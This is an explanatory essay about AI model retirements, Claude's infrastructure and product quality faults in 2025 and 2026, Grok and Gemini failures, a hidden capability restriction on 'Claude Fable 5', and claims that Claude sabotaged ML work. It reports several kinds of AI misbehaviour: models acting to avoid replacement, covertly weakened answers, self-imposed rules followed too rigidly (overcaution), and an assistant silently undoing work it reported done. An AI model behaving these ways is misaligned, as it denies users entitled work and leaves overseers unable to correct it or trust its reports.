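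On January 30, 2026, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 suits against the company be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o is a defective product, so their claims cover far more than the few days of the April update. In August the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits on October 14, citing sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). No court has yet tested any of these allegations at trial.

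Better evidence for moving people off GPT-4o comes from comparisons with its successor. In October 2025, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and giving specific advice, though it still missed harmful patterns over a long conversation. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have had these symptoms anyway, but with so many vulnerable users, even a modest improvement in how a model responds could help thousands of people.

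The people most attached to GPT-4o may also have been among those at greatest risk from it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use could have made them lonelier, or lonely people could have used ChatGPT more. Either way, suddenly removing GPT-4o would take away something that people in difficulty relied on.

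This makes an abrupt withdrawal hard to defend unless the danger is immediate. Switching sensitive conversations to another model was a reasonable compromise because it reduced exposure to the flaw without ending everyone's access, though many users resented it. OpenAI had done this for more than four months, so it could probably have given more than 15 days' notice without much additional risk. The few people still using GPT-4o would have faced its remaining flaws for longer, but they would have had more time to find other support or adapt their work.

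### Anthropic's approach to retirement

To make retiring a model less final, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It listed four downsides of retiring models: the loss to users who value a model, the loss to research, safety risks from models that in tests act to avoid being replaced, and, most speculatively, harm to the models themselves.

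Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic then published a guidance page for people changing models.

Anthropic can preserve a model's weights without keeping the model available to the public. It still retires most models because, it explains, the cost of serving them publicly rises roughly in proportion to their number. Stored weights make a retirement reversible, and they would let Anthropic repeat an old test or investigate a flaw reported years later. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi called the promises excellent first steps but wanted practical ways to preserve some access for users.

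Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its app can still choose the model, and others can request it through the API. Anthropic kept it available partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and has not promised to do the same for other models. Continued access would be harder to justify for a model like GPT-4o, because the people most likely to ask for it might also be those most at risk from its flaws.

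## The developer's record: Claude's quality faults in 2025 and 2026

The quality of a model's answers depends on the servers and software that run it, as well as on its weights. Faults in the servers and software made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026. Anthropic published a post-mortem each time, each describing three faults. None of the six involved a change to the model's weights, so pinning a snapshot would not have protected a customer from them.

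### Requests sent to the wrong servers

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic was preparing to let Claude Sonnet 4 take in up to a million tokens at once, and it set up separate servers for these long requests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing error began sending some shorter requests to those servers on August 5, and users got worse answers. Anthropic did not explain why the servers handled short requests badly.

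At first the error affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across its servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. This figure is higher than 16% because it is a share of people, and most people send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

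However, the routing was "sticky", so a server that had answered one request was likely to get the follow-up messages too. Suppose 1,000 people each have a conversation of 20 messages, and 1% of all messages go to the wrong servers. If each message were routed independently, about 180 people would be affected, nearly all of them only once or twice. With perfectly sticky routing, ten people would get bad answers throughout and the other 990 would notice nothing. The same number of messages is misrouted in both cases, but sticky routing concentrates the harm on a few people, whose complaints may then sound exaggerated to everyone else.

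Customers who bought Claude through a cloud reseller were much less exposed. On Amazon Bedrock, the misdirected share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google Cloud it stayed below 0.0004%. Anthropic began releasing the fix on September 4 and finished on its own platforms and Google Cloud by September 16. It finished on Bedrock by September 18, according to a later version of its post-mortem.

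### Corrupted output

On August 25 Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on some of its API servers, which used Google's TPU chips. An optimization meant to make Claude faster then occasionally gave a high probability to a word or character that didn't belong. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but not the versions cloud resellers offered.

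Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem quickly. In a status notice of August 29, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), it reported that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers because of an update to the inference stack, the software that runs a trained model. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, put the duration at 56.5 hours. The notice doesn't mention stray characters, but its dates match those of the corrupted output. The fault persisted in Sonnet 4 until September 2, five days after Anthropic rolled back the update for Opus 4.1.

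### How Claude lost the likeliest word

A third fault came from the compiler that translates engineers' code into instructions for TPU chips. The fault could remove the most likely next word from the list Claude chooses from.

Suppose Claude has written "The capital of Australia is" and needs another word. The software ranks the possible words by probability and typically keeps the most probable ones, in order, until their probabilities total at least 99%. It discards the rest, rescales the kept probabilities to total 100%, and uses them to draw a word at random. The probabilities below are invented.

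| Next word | Original probability | After discarding unlikely words | If the fault removes "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 90.9% | 0% |
| Sydney | 6% | 6.1% | 66.7% |
| the | 3% | 3.0% | 33.3% |
| All others | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The fault raises the chance of the wrong answer, Sydney, from about 6% to 67%. If the customer set the temperature to zero, so that Claude always used the most likely word, it would answer Sydney every time.

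Anthropic had seen a similar problem in December 2024, when it found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely word at a temperature of zero. It added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers believed they had found the cause. Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Two steps could therefore identify different words as the most likely, and the most likely word could drop out. On August 26 Anthropic released code that corrected the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.

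But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method, called approximate top-k, to find the most likely words. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among very unlikely words, where they would hardly matter. But it returned completely wrong results, and could lose the most likely word, with some model configurations and when the chip processed certain numbers of requests together. These mistakes reached users after the workaround was removed.

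The bug was hard to reproduce because it could appear or vanish depending on which calculations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic first found the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code there on September 4. User reports about Claude Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, and Anthropic rolled that model back on September 12. It also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had been unable to reproduce the bug there.

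For a lasting repair, Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was only slightly slower. The switch could still change some answers, and Anthropic warned that in rare cases customers might get better results by readjusting the setting that determines how many unlikely words to discard.

### Less reasoning, lost reasoning and shorter answers

The 2026 faults were in the product layer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces them to three changes that affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork (an agent for office work) and the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents). The API was unaffected, so the changes may have caused problems for downstream developers who had built products with the toolkit, but not for those who called the API directly.

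On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks, but its results were slightly less intelligent. The release notes, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, described medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness".

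Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. In early April Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended the change on the forum Hacker News, saying that a message in the program had told users about it and let them opt out. One user replied that they had missed the message and lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic says it reversed the change on April 7, and it now calls the change the wrong tradeoff.

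A bug introduced on March 26 erased Claude's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for an edit stay available to the model. It also temporarily caches a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. When a user returned after more than an hour, the copy was usually gone and the service had to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once at that point to reduce the amount of processing.

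A bug made the program clear Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, Claude could lose even the reasoning behind that task. It then carried on without any record of why it had started, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic thinks the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because each deletion changed the conversation so that it no longer matched the cached copy.

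The bug started only after a session had been idle for an hour, but such breaks were common. In a blog post, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on one computer and estimated spending more time in old sessions than in new ones. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. To limit this, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that asked for at most 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal tests. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time, ran a wider set of tests, and found that the limit lowered both Opus 4.6's and Opus 4.7's scores by 3% on one of them. Anthropic removed the line on April 20. It didn't name the test or say whether the 3% was a relative fall or percentage points.

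### How long the faults lasted

The table takes its main dates from the post-mortems and counts the days from a fault's introduction to its fix.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Days | Other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 | Fix complete on Anthropic's platforms and Google Cloud by September 16 (42 days), and on Bedrock by September 18 (44 days) |
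| Corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 | Ended on August 28 for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, but a notice on August 29 described the Opus 4 rollback as unfinished |
| Compiler fault | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) | 9–10 (Haiku 3.5), 17–18 (Opus 3) | A status notice gives August 26 to September 5 for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 |
| Lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 | Cherny gives March 3 as the start; release notes show a fix for Pro and Max subscribers only on April 22 (49 days) |
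| Erased reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 | None |
| Length limit | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 | None |

Most of the differences are small. The post-mortem gives both August 25 and August 26 for the code that exposed the compiler fault. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, gives August 26.

The difference over reasoning effort matters more. According to Claude Code's release notes, the April 7 release restored the high default only for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who connect through an API key or a cloud platform. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got it in version 2.1.117, released on April 22, according to the copy of the notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*. A weekly summary from Anthropic lists the same change under April 20–24. For Max subscribers, the lower default therefore seems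 to have lasted seven weeks. It continued for two days after April 20, the date by which Anthropic says it had resolved all three problems.

The dates also show that Anthropic usually took longer to find a fault than to fix it. It removed the length limit as soon as a test revealed its effect, and it needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the erased reasoning. The routing error was an exception, since getting the finished fix onto every platform took another 12 to 14 days. Anthropic knew it had lowered the effort setting and heard complaints soon afterward, but took a month to decide that the users were right.

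### Why the faults were hard to find

Ordinary quality tests are too noisy to reveal a fault that affects few requests. Suppose Claude normally completes 70% of the tasks in a test, but only 35% when requests go to the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go there, the average score falls by only 0.28 points. The score on a 1,000-task test can easily move by a point or more by chance, so nobody would notice. In the worst hour the fall would have been 5.6 points, but a test could have detected it only if its requests were routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic ran regular tests in 2025, but not continuously on the live service. Claude also often recovers from a single mistake, so a wrong word in the middle of a task might not change the final score.

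User reports were difficult to interpret too. People complain about Claude's quality even when nothing has changed, and as Willison observed in 2025, such complaints are often unfounded. In both years Anthropic had trouble telling the early reports from normal variation. When complaints surged on August 29, 2025, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change, which had seemed routine.

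The faults also overlapped. In late August 2025, one user might have seen Thai characters, another a wrong word, and a third might have received generally poor answers, while most people had no trouble. In 2026, the effects depended on the user's plan, the model and how long a session had been idle. Each set of reports looked like one vague decline, and engineers who searched for a single cause were unlikely to find one.

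Reading the affected conversations would have helped, but Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when engineers can do so, especially if the user hasn't submitted the conversation as feedback. Anthropic promised tools that would let engineers investigate reports without weakening those protections, and asked users to send in bad answers with the feedback button or command.

In 2026 many of Anthropic's staff used a build of Claude Code for testing new features, not the version customers had. An internal experiment made the bug that erased reasoning harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. The faulty code had already passed reviews by people and by software, as well as several kinds of automated test. Most of those tests probably didn't include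 a session left idle for an hour and then resumed.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated review tool. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it concerns one bug that engineers already knew about. Anthropic also didn't report how many false alarms the tool raises on code without bugs.

### The promises of 2025 and the failures of 2026

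In September 2025 Anthropic promised tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, continuous quality tests on the live service, and faster tools for investigating complaints. It had already added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

These measures may have worked where Anthropic applied them. In 2026 it could immediately confirm that the API and the servers running the models were healthy, which it couldn't have done in August 2025. But the new faults were in the product built on the API. A test that sends a question straight to the model won't reveal that Claude Code is deleting the model's reasoning between turns, or that a new line in Claude Code's system prompt has made the answers worse.

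Anthropic did less well on its promise of more sensitive tests. Its tests did not initially reproduce any of the problems that users reported in 2026, and those it ran before adding the length limit were too narrow to show the loss in quality. Faster tools don't seem to have shortened the wait for an explanation much. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and published its explanation on April 23, seven weeks after the first change. In 2025 it had published 43 days after the first fault appeared.

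After the 2026 faults Anthropic made a longer list of promises:

- more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code;
- every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of tests on each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of individual lines;
- changes that might make Claude less intelligent will get a trial period, more tests and a gradual rollout;
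- the code review tool will see more of the related code;
- the company will explain product decisions on a new account on X, @ClaudeDevs, and on GitHub.

The promise about system prompts is the most convincing, because a broader test revealed the effect of the length limit once Anthropic ran it. A gradual rollout alone would probably have missed such a small loss. Having staff use the public version should help with bugs like the erased reasoning, though the display change might still have hidden that bug from many of them. None of the new tests would have settled the question of reasoning effort, because Anthropic's tests had already shown a small loss of intelligence. Its mistake was to think users would accept that loss in return for speed.

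Anthropic has since disclosed a related change in Claude Code's release notes for November 4, 2026. It removed a fix that had preserved Claude's earlier reasoning when someone resumed a conversation begun on an older version, and warned that this reasoning "can now be dropped" (Anthropic, 2026). The warning is one line in a list of dozens, so many users won't have seen it, but anyone whose old conversation went wrong could find a possible explanation there.

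### Reactions and compensation

Engineers mostly welcomed the 2025 account, which was unusually detailed on technical matters. Willison was glad of the detail but thought Anthropic's reputation for running its models reliably had suffered. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* collected other reactions. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologized and said it had been a rough summer. Clive Chan, an engineer at OpenAI, praised the people who had found the bugs. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of chip was worth the trouble, since every change has to work equally well on all three.

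Anthropic had shown a short program that reproduced the compiler fault, but it only printed its results for someone to read. Mike Hearn criticized this on Hacker News and wanted a unit test, a small automatic check that fails whenever a particular piece of code gives the wrong answer. This is a good point, because a noisy test of Claude's overall quality is a poor way to detect that a sorting step has lost its first item. The bug was intermittent, so the check would have had to cover many combinations of settings, but it could have run every time an engineer changed the code.

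In 2026 users were much angrier, partly because of what Anthropic had told them before the post-mortem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It later described some of the changes as improvements for users. Some customers canceled their subscriptions, and several complained that Anthropic had "gaslit" them. When Fortune (2026) asked about the complaints for an article on April 14, Anthropic declined to answer specific questions on the record. By then it had fixed the erased reasoning and restored the higher effort setting for some customers.

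LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) quotes Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of a software consultancy, who considered the post-mortem detailed and constructive but late. Jethwa wanted companies to tell users that they are investigating a problem even before they know the cause. Anthropic had done this in 2025, when it published status notices on August 29, September 9 and September 12 before its full explanation. An early notice would have saved some users from searching for mistakes in their own code or prompts.

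On April 23, 2026, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers, which The Decoder describes as compensation. The reset restored the full allowance that subscribers get for a set period. This was a suitable remedy for the bug that had drained those allowances too quickly, and Anthropic could apply it to everyone without working out who had been affected. A subscriber who had just reached the limit gained a lot, but one whose allowance had recently renewed gained almost nothing. People who had already canceled got nothing. Neither did customers who pay for Claude Code by the token, although they encountered the same faults and may have paid more because of the caching problem. The reset also didn't make up for lost working time. Anthropic offered no compensation in its 2025 post-mortem.

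### How far to trust a company's own account

Outside measurements support the users' general complaint but can't confirm Anthropic's explanation. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before reading enough of it. Lower effort and lost reasoning could each explain this change. The sessions came from users with demanding work and may not be typical.

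Cherny disputed part of Laurenzo's analysis, which put the fall in reasoning at about 67% by late February. Claude Code no longer showed most reasoning to users or stored it in the session files, so measuring reasoning from those files could show a decline that hadn't happened. But Cherny also said that on February 9 Anthropic had begun letting Opus 4.6 decide how long to reason. The post-mortem doesn't count this as a fault, and the earliest change it lists is from March 4. If Claude Code did get worse in February, the three faults can't be the whole explanation.

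Other figures are harder to use. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, reported a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, compared with 3% in Anthropic's test. The two measured different things. Kennedy's team tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks over a period when several faults were active, while Anthropic tested the effect of one line of a system prompt. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. Such a small difference between two models isn't evidence that Claude Code had deteriorated.

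Users also suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. In both post-mortems the company denied deliberately making its models worse, and in 2025 it specifically denied doing so because of demand. That can be true of the models even while a product gets worse. When Anthropic lowered the default effort, it knowingly accepted slightly less intelligent answers to gain speed and use fewer tokens. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the faults had specific technical causes. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* suspected that Anthropic cleared old reasoning to cut costs and used speed as an excuse. Both motives could have played a part, since clearing the reasoning would make a resumed session faster for the user and cheaper to run, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

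InfoQ describes two further complaints that the post-mortem doesn't address. Some users reported that Claude Code was handing parts of their work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. They could see this only in detailed logs. Another user found that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had removed the length limit, and got better results by counteracting them. Those could be older instructions that Anthropic never meant to remove, so their presence doesn't show that the fix failed.

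The 2025 post-mortem is better evidence than the 2026 one in one respect, because Anthropic published the share of requests that went to the wrong servers on three platforms. Calculating exposure also requires the number of requests, which Anthropic didn't publish. For the 2026 faults, it published neither the share of sessions affected nor the number of users, and its only measure of harm was the 3% loss on a test it didn't name.

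Outsiders can check Anthropic's release notes to see when each group of Claude Code users got the higher effort setting back. Changes to the servers behind the API leave no comparable public record, so customers have to rely on Anthropic's dates for the 2025 faults. Customers also cannot easily judge a change that a company hides from them, such as the restriction in Claude Fable 5, a later model.

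## Outside reports: Gemini's images, Grok, and Claude's hidden restriction

A developer that finds a flaw in its own model can choose when to explain it. When users find the flaw first, they publish the evidence, and the developer has to respond while it is still investigating. This happened to Google in 2024 and to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2025 and 2026. In June 2026, critics of Anthropic objected to a restriction on Claude that the company had imposed on purpose and described in its own safety report.

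### Gemini's false historical pictures

Image generators tend to reproduce stereotypes from their training data, so requests for pictures of doctors may produce mostly white men. Google tried to correct this in the image feature it added to its chatbot, now called Gemini, on February 1, 2024. About three weeks later, users were sharing pictures in which Gemini had given Nazi-era German soldiers and the founders of the United States a range of skin colors. Google acknowledged the inaccuracies on February 21 and stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people the next day.

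In a blog post on February 23, Google said that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks, but it took six months. On August 28, 2024, Google announced that pictures of people would return with a new image model, at first only for paying subscribers using English. The feature still would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. In its February explanation, Google did not say whether the faulty tuning was in the model's weights or in the product layer, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from retraining rather than caution about a second failure.

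### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies to posts on the social network X, where anyone can read its answers. On July 8, 2025, it made antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The same day xAI began deleting the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. It published an apology and an explanation on July 12.

According to xAI, the cause was an update to the product layer, not the language model. The update restored old instructions that told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about giving offense, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok could answer an extremist post with an extremist reply. xAI removed the instructions after about 16 hours.

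Journalists had already identified another possible cause, a line that xAI had added to Grok's public system prompt days earlier. The line encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI deleted it on July 8, which made it look like the cause, but the company attributed the behavior to different instructions. Both could have contributed, and only xAI could test this by running the old system with each instruction removed in turn.

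Outsiders could see the public prompt only because of an earlier failure. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock. Those measures did not stop the July update from going live less than two months later.

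### Grok's sexualized images

Around the start of 2026, users found that they could reply to a photograph on X and have Grok undress the person in it or put them in a bikini. Many of the people harmed had never used Grok, so they couldn't protect themselves by changing a setting or switching to another product. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. At that rate, each day without a fix meant about 270,000 more sexualized images. The estimate doesn't show how many were made from photographs of real people.

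X, which xAI owns, introduced limits in stages while governments took action of their own.

| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| January 9 | X limits image requests in replies to Grok to paying subscribers, but free users can still make images in the separate Grok app |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| January 12 | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opens a formal investigation of X |
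| January 14 | X announces that no user, paying or not, can have Grok on X edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing; California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation under the Digital Services Act |
| February 3 | The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opens an investigation |
| February 17 | Ireland's Data Protection Commission opens an inquiry |

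The January 9 limit reduced the number of people who could easily make the images, but it didn't fix the flaw, and it made the abuse look like a benefit of subscribing. X argued that payment would make abusers easier to identify. That might deter some people, but it doesn't help someone whose picture is already circulating. The January 14 limit targeted the harmful requests themselves, but Reuters reported in early February that its journalists could still get sexualized images of real people from Grok for most of the prompts they tried, including when they told it the person had not consented.

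X could have switched off all editing of pictures of people, as Google had done with Gemini's image generation of people. Users would have lost many harmless edits, but the editing feature would have stopped producing new abuse at once, and xAI could have tested narrower limits before restoring it. A full pause makes most sense when the harm is serious, falls on people who never chose the product, and comes from requests that the developer can't yet reliably separate from harmless ones. All three conditions applied to Grok. Google responded more strongly than X did, even though Gemini's historical pictures, while offensive and false, did much less damage to any one person.

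Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok entirely, a step X had not taken. Malaysia restored access on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1, after X had promised further safeguards. A national block also stops people from using Grok for everything else, and it leaves the feature running in other countries.

### What Anthropic hid in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described three new sets of classifiers to filter risky requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means using Claude's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the user would see a notice.

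Anthropic described another restriction in the system card, a 319-page safety report published with the model, but did not mention it in the announcement. The restriction applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer requests about this work, but Anthropic would weaken the answers without telling the user. In the original wording, which Willison (2026) quoted the next day, Anthropic said that the safeguards would not be visible.

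Anthropic listed three possible methods for the restriction: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's activations, or adding a small set of trained weights. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. That could still be a large share of those organizations' requests. If they sent 0.1% of all requests, roughly 30% of theirs would have got weakened answers. The share would be lower if they used Claude more than most customers do, which seems likely for AI developers.

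Criticism began within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologized on June 10 and promised to make the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. According to the statement in Fortune (2026), flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 "starting this week". The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new behavior on June 11.

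Anthropic then suspended access to the entire model on June 12 for a different reason, a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It later restored access.

### The case for the restriction and the case against hiding it

The safety argument in the revised card is that Claude could help other developers build powerful systems with similar risks but weaker safeguards, although Anthropic (2026) is uncertain how severe this danger is. Its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction also works on customers who would ignore the terms.

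This is an argument for restricting Claude's help, but hiding the restriction needs a separate argument. The most obvious one is that hiding it has a real advantage against determined customers: a visible block shows them which requests to reword, while a hidden one leaves them unsure whether they have triggered anything. But the same argument applies to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the immediate harm could be far worse, and Anthropic had chosen visible switching for both.

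A hidden restriction can do serious harm to honest users. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to improve a training method and gets a deliberately weakened answer. The researcher may conclude that the method doesn't work and drop a good idea, or spend a week looking for a bug. Someone who sees that Opus 4.8 answered can use another model or check the result more carefully.

Hiding the restriction also makes its mistakes hard to correct. Anthropic admits that its classifiers flag some harmless requests. Users can report these mistakes if they see a notice, but without one they have no reason to suspect that a classifier caused a poor answer. The company would have had to find nearly all such errors itself.

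Many critics were angrier about the secrecy than about the visible safeguards, even though the visible ones could affect up to 5% of sessions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters, but called the hidden restriction the damaging part. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the hidden restriction strengthened the claim that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

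Some objections apply equally to a visible restriction. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while limiting everyone else's, which would increase its power over competitors. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the limits would hold back people who develop AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

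Anthropic kept the category and changed what happens when a classifier flags a request. In its apps, the most recent Opus model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. On the API, the request fails by default and the response includes a machine-readable category. Developers can program their products to try another model when this happens, or have Anthropic's servers switch models automatically. According to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), Anthropic's documentation warns that harmless machine learning work can also trigger this category.

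The reversal was a partial fix, but it suited the problem Anthropic had conceded. It removed the deception within about two days and left the argument over access for later. Withdrawing Fable 5 would have taken a useful model from everyone to protect the few organizations affected. Anthropic could reasonably have switched off just this restriction until the visible version was ready, since the company was unsure how severe the risk was.

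### The sabotage allegations of November 2026

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 with a different kind of limit. The company disclosed in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it had held back some AI research skills during training, including improving the design of language models and writing kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. In these areas the new model performs at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic added that it does not alter these skills while the model is serving users, and that requests on a small set of related topics visibly switch to Opus 5.

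Two weeks later, users began accusing Claude of sabotaging their work. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) traces the dispute to a November 24 post on X by developer Pietro Schirano, who claimed that Claude would try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". Schirano had written a tool to send such work to competing models instead.

On November 27, a developer called Astropulse claimed that Claude had held back a training project. As evidence, Astropulse compared a run that Claude managed for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon managed for only 4,000. Astropulse also had Gemini review other projects, and Gemini reported "active decisions" by Claude to slow them down.

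Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company called Keeper AI, wanted to filter people by race and estimated IQ. Kozloski alleged that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged the IQ model. The records Kozloski posted appear to show Claude agreeing to add the race policy, then removing it without reporting this. A tool that reports work as done and then undoes it is a problem whatever the work is, though some readers objected to the product itself.

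Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, answered Schirano on November 25 and posted a longer reply two days later. Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work or that it weakened Claude's answers about AI research at the time of use. Arbus thought some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too rigidly. According to KIberblick, Arbus added that this also happens with Opus 5.5, which did not have Fable 5.2's training changes, and in work unrelated to machine learning. Arbus advised users to ask Claude to list the rules it had made and remove those they didn't want.

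The evidence for sabotage is weak. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) found only screenshots and personal accounts, with no complete logs or repeatable experiments. Astropulse's comparison used one run per model, and the number of steps means little if the two models chose different training settings. A review by a competing model is also poor evidence of intent, especially if the user asks it to look for sabotage.

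Claude's admissions don't settle the matter either. Schirano reported that Claude would call its actions a mistake when confronted, but Breunig points out that a model will almost always apologize to an angry user, even after making a good choice.

Breunig had a similar problem without any sign of sabotage. During some unusual experiments, Claude treated passing remarks as instructions and changed several variables before the next run without saying so. GPT and GLM models did much the same, as did models with their guardrails removed. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely solved the problem. This is one person's experience, but the same ordinary behavior could explain at least some of the complaints.

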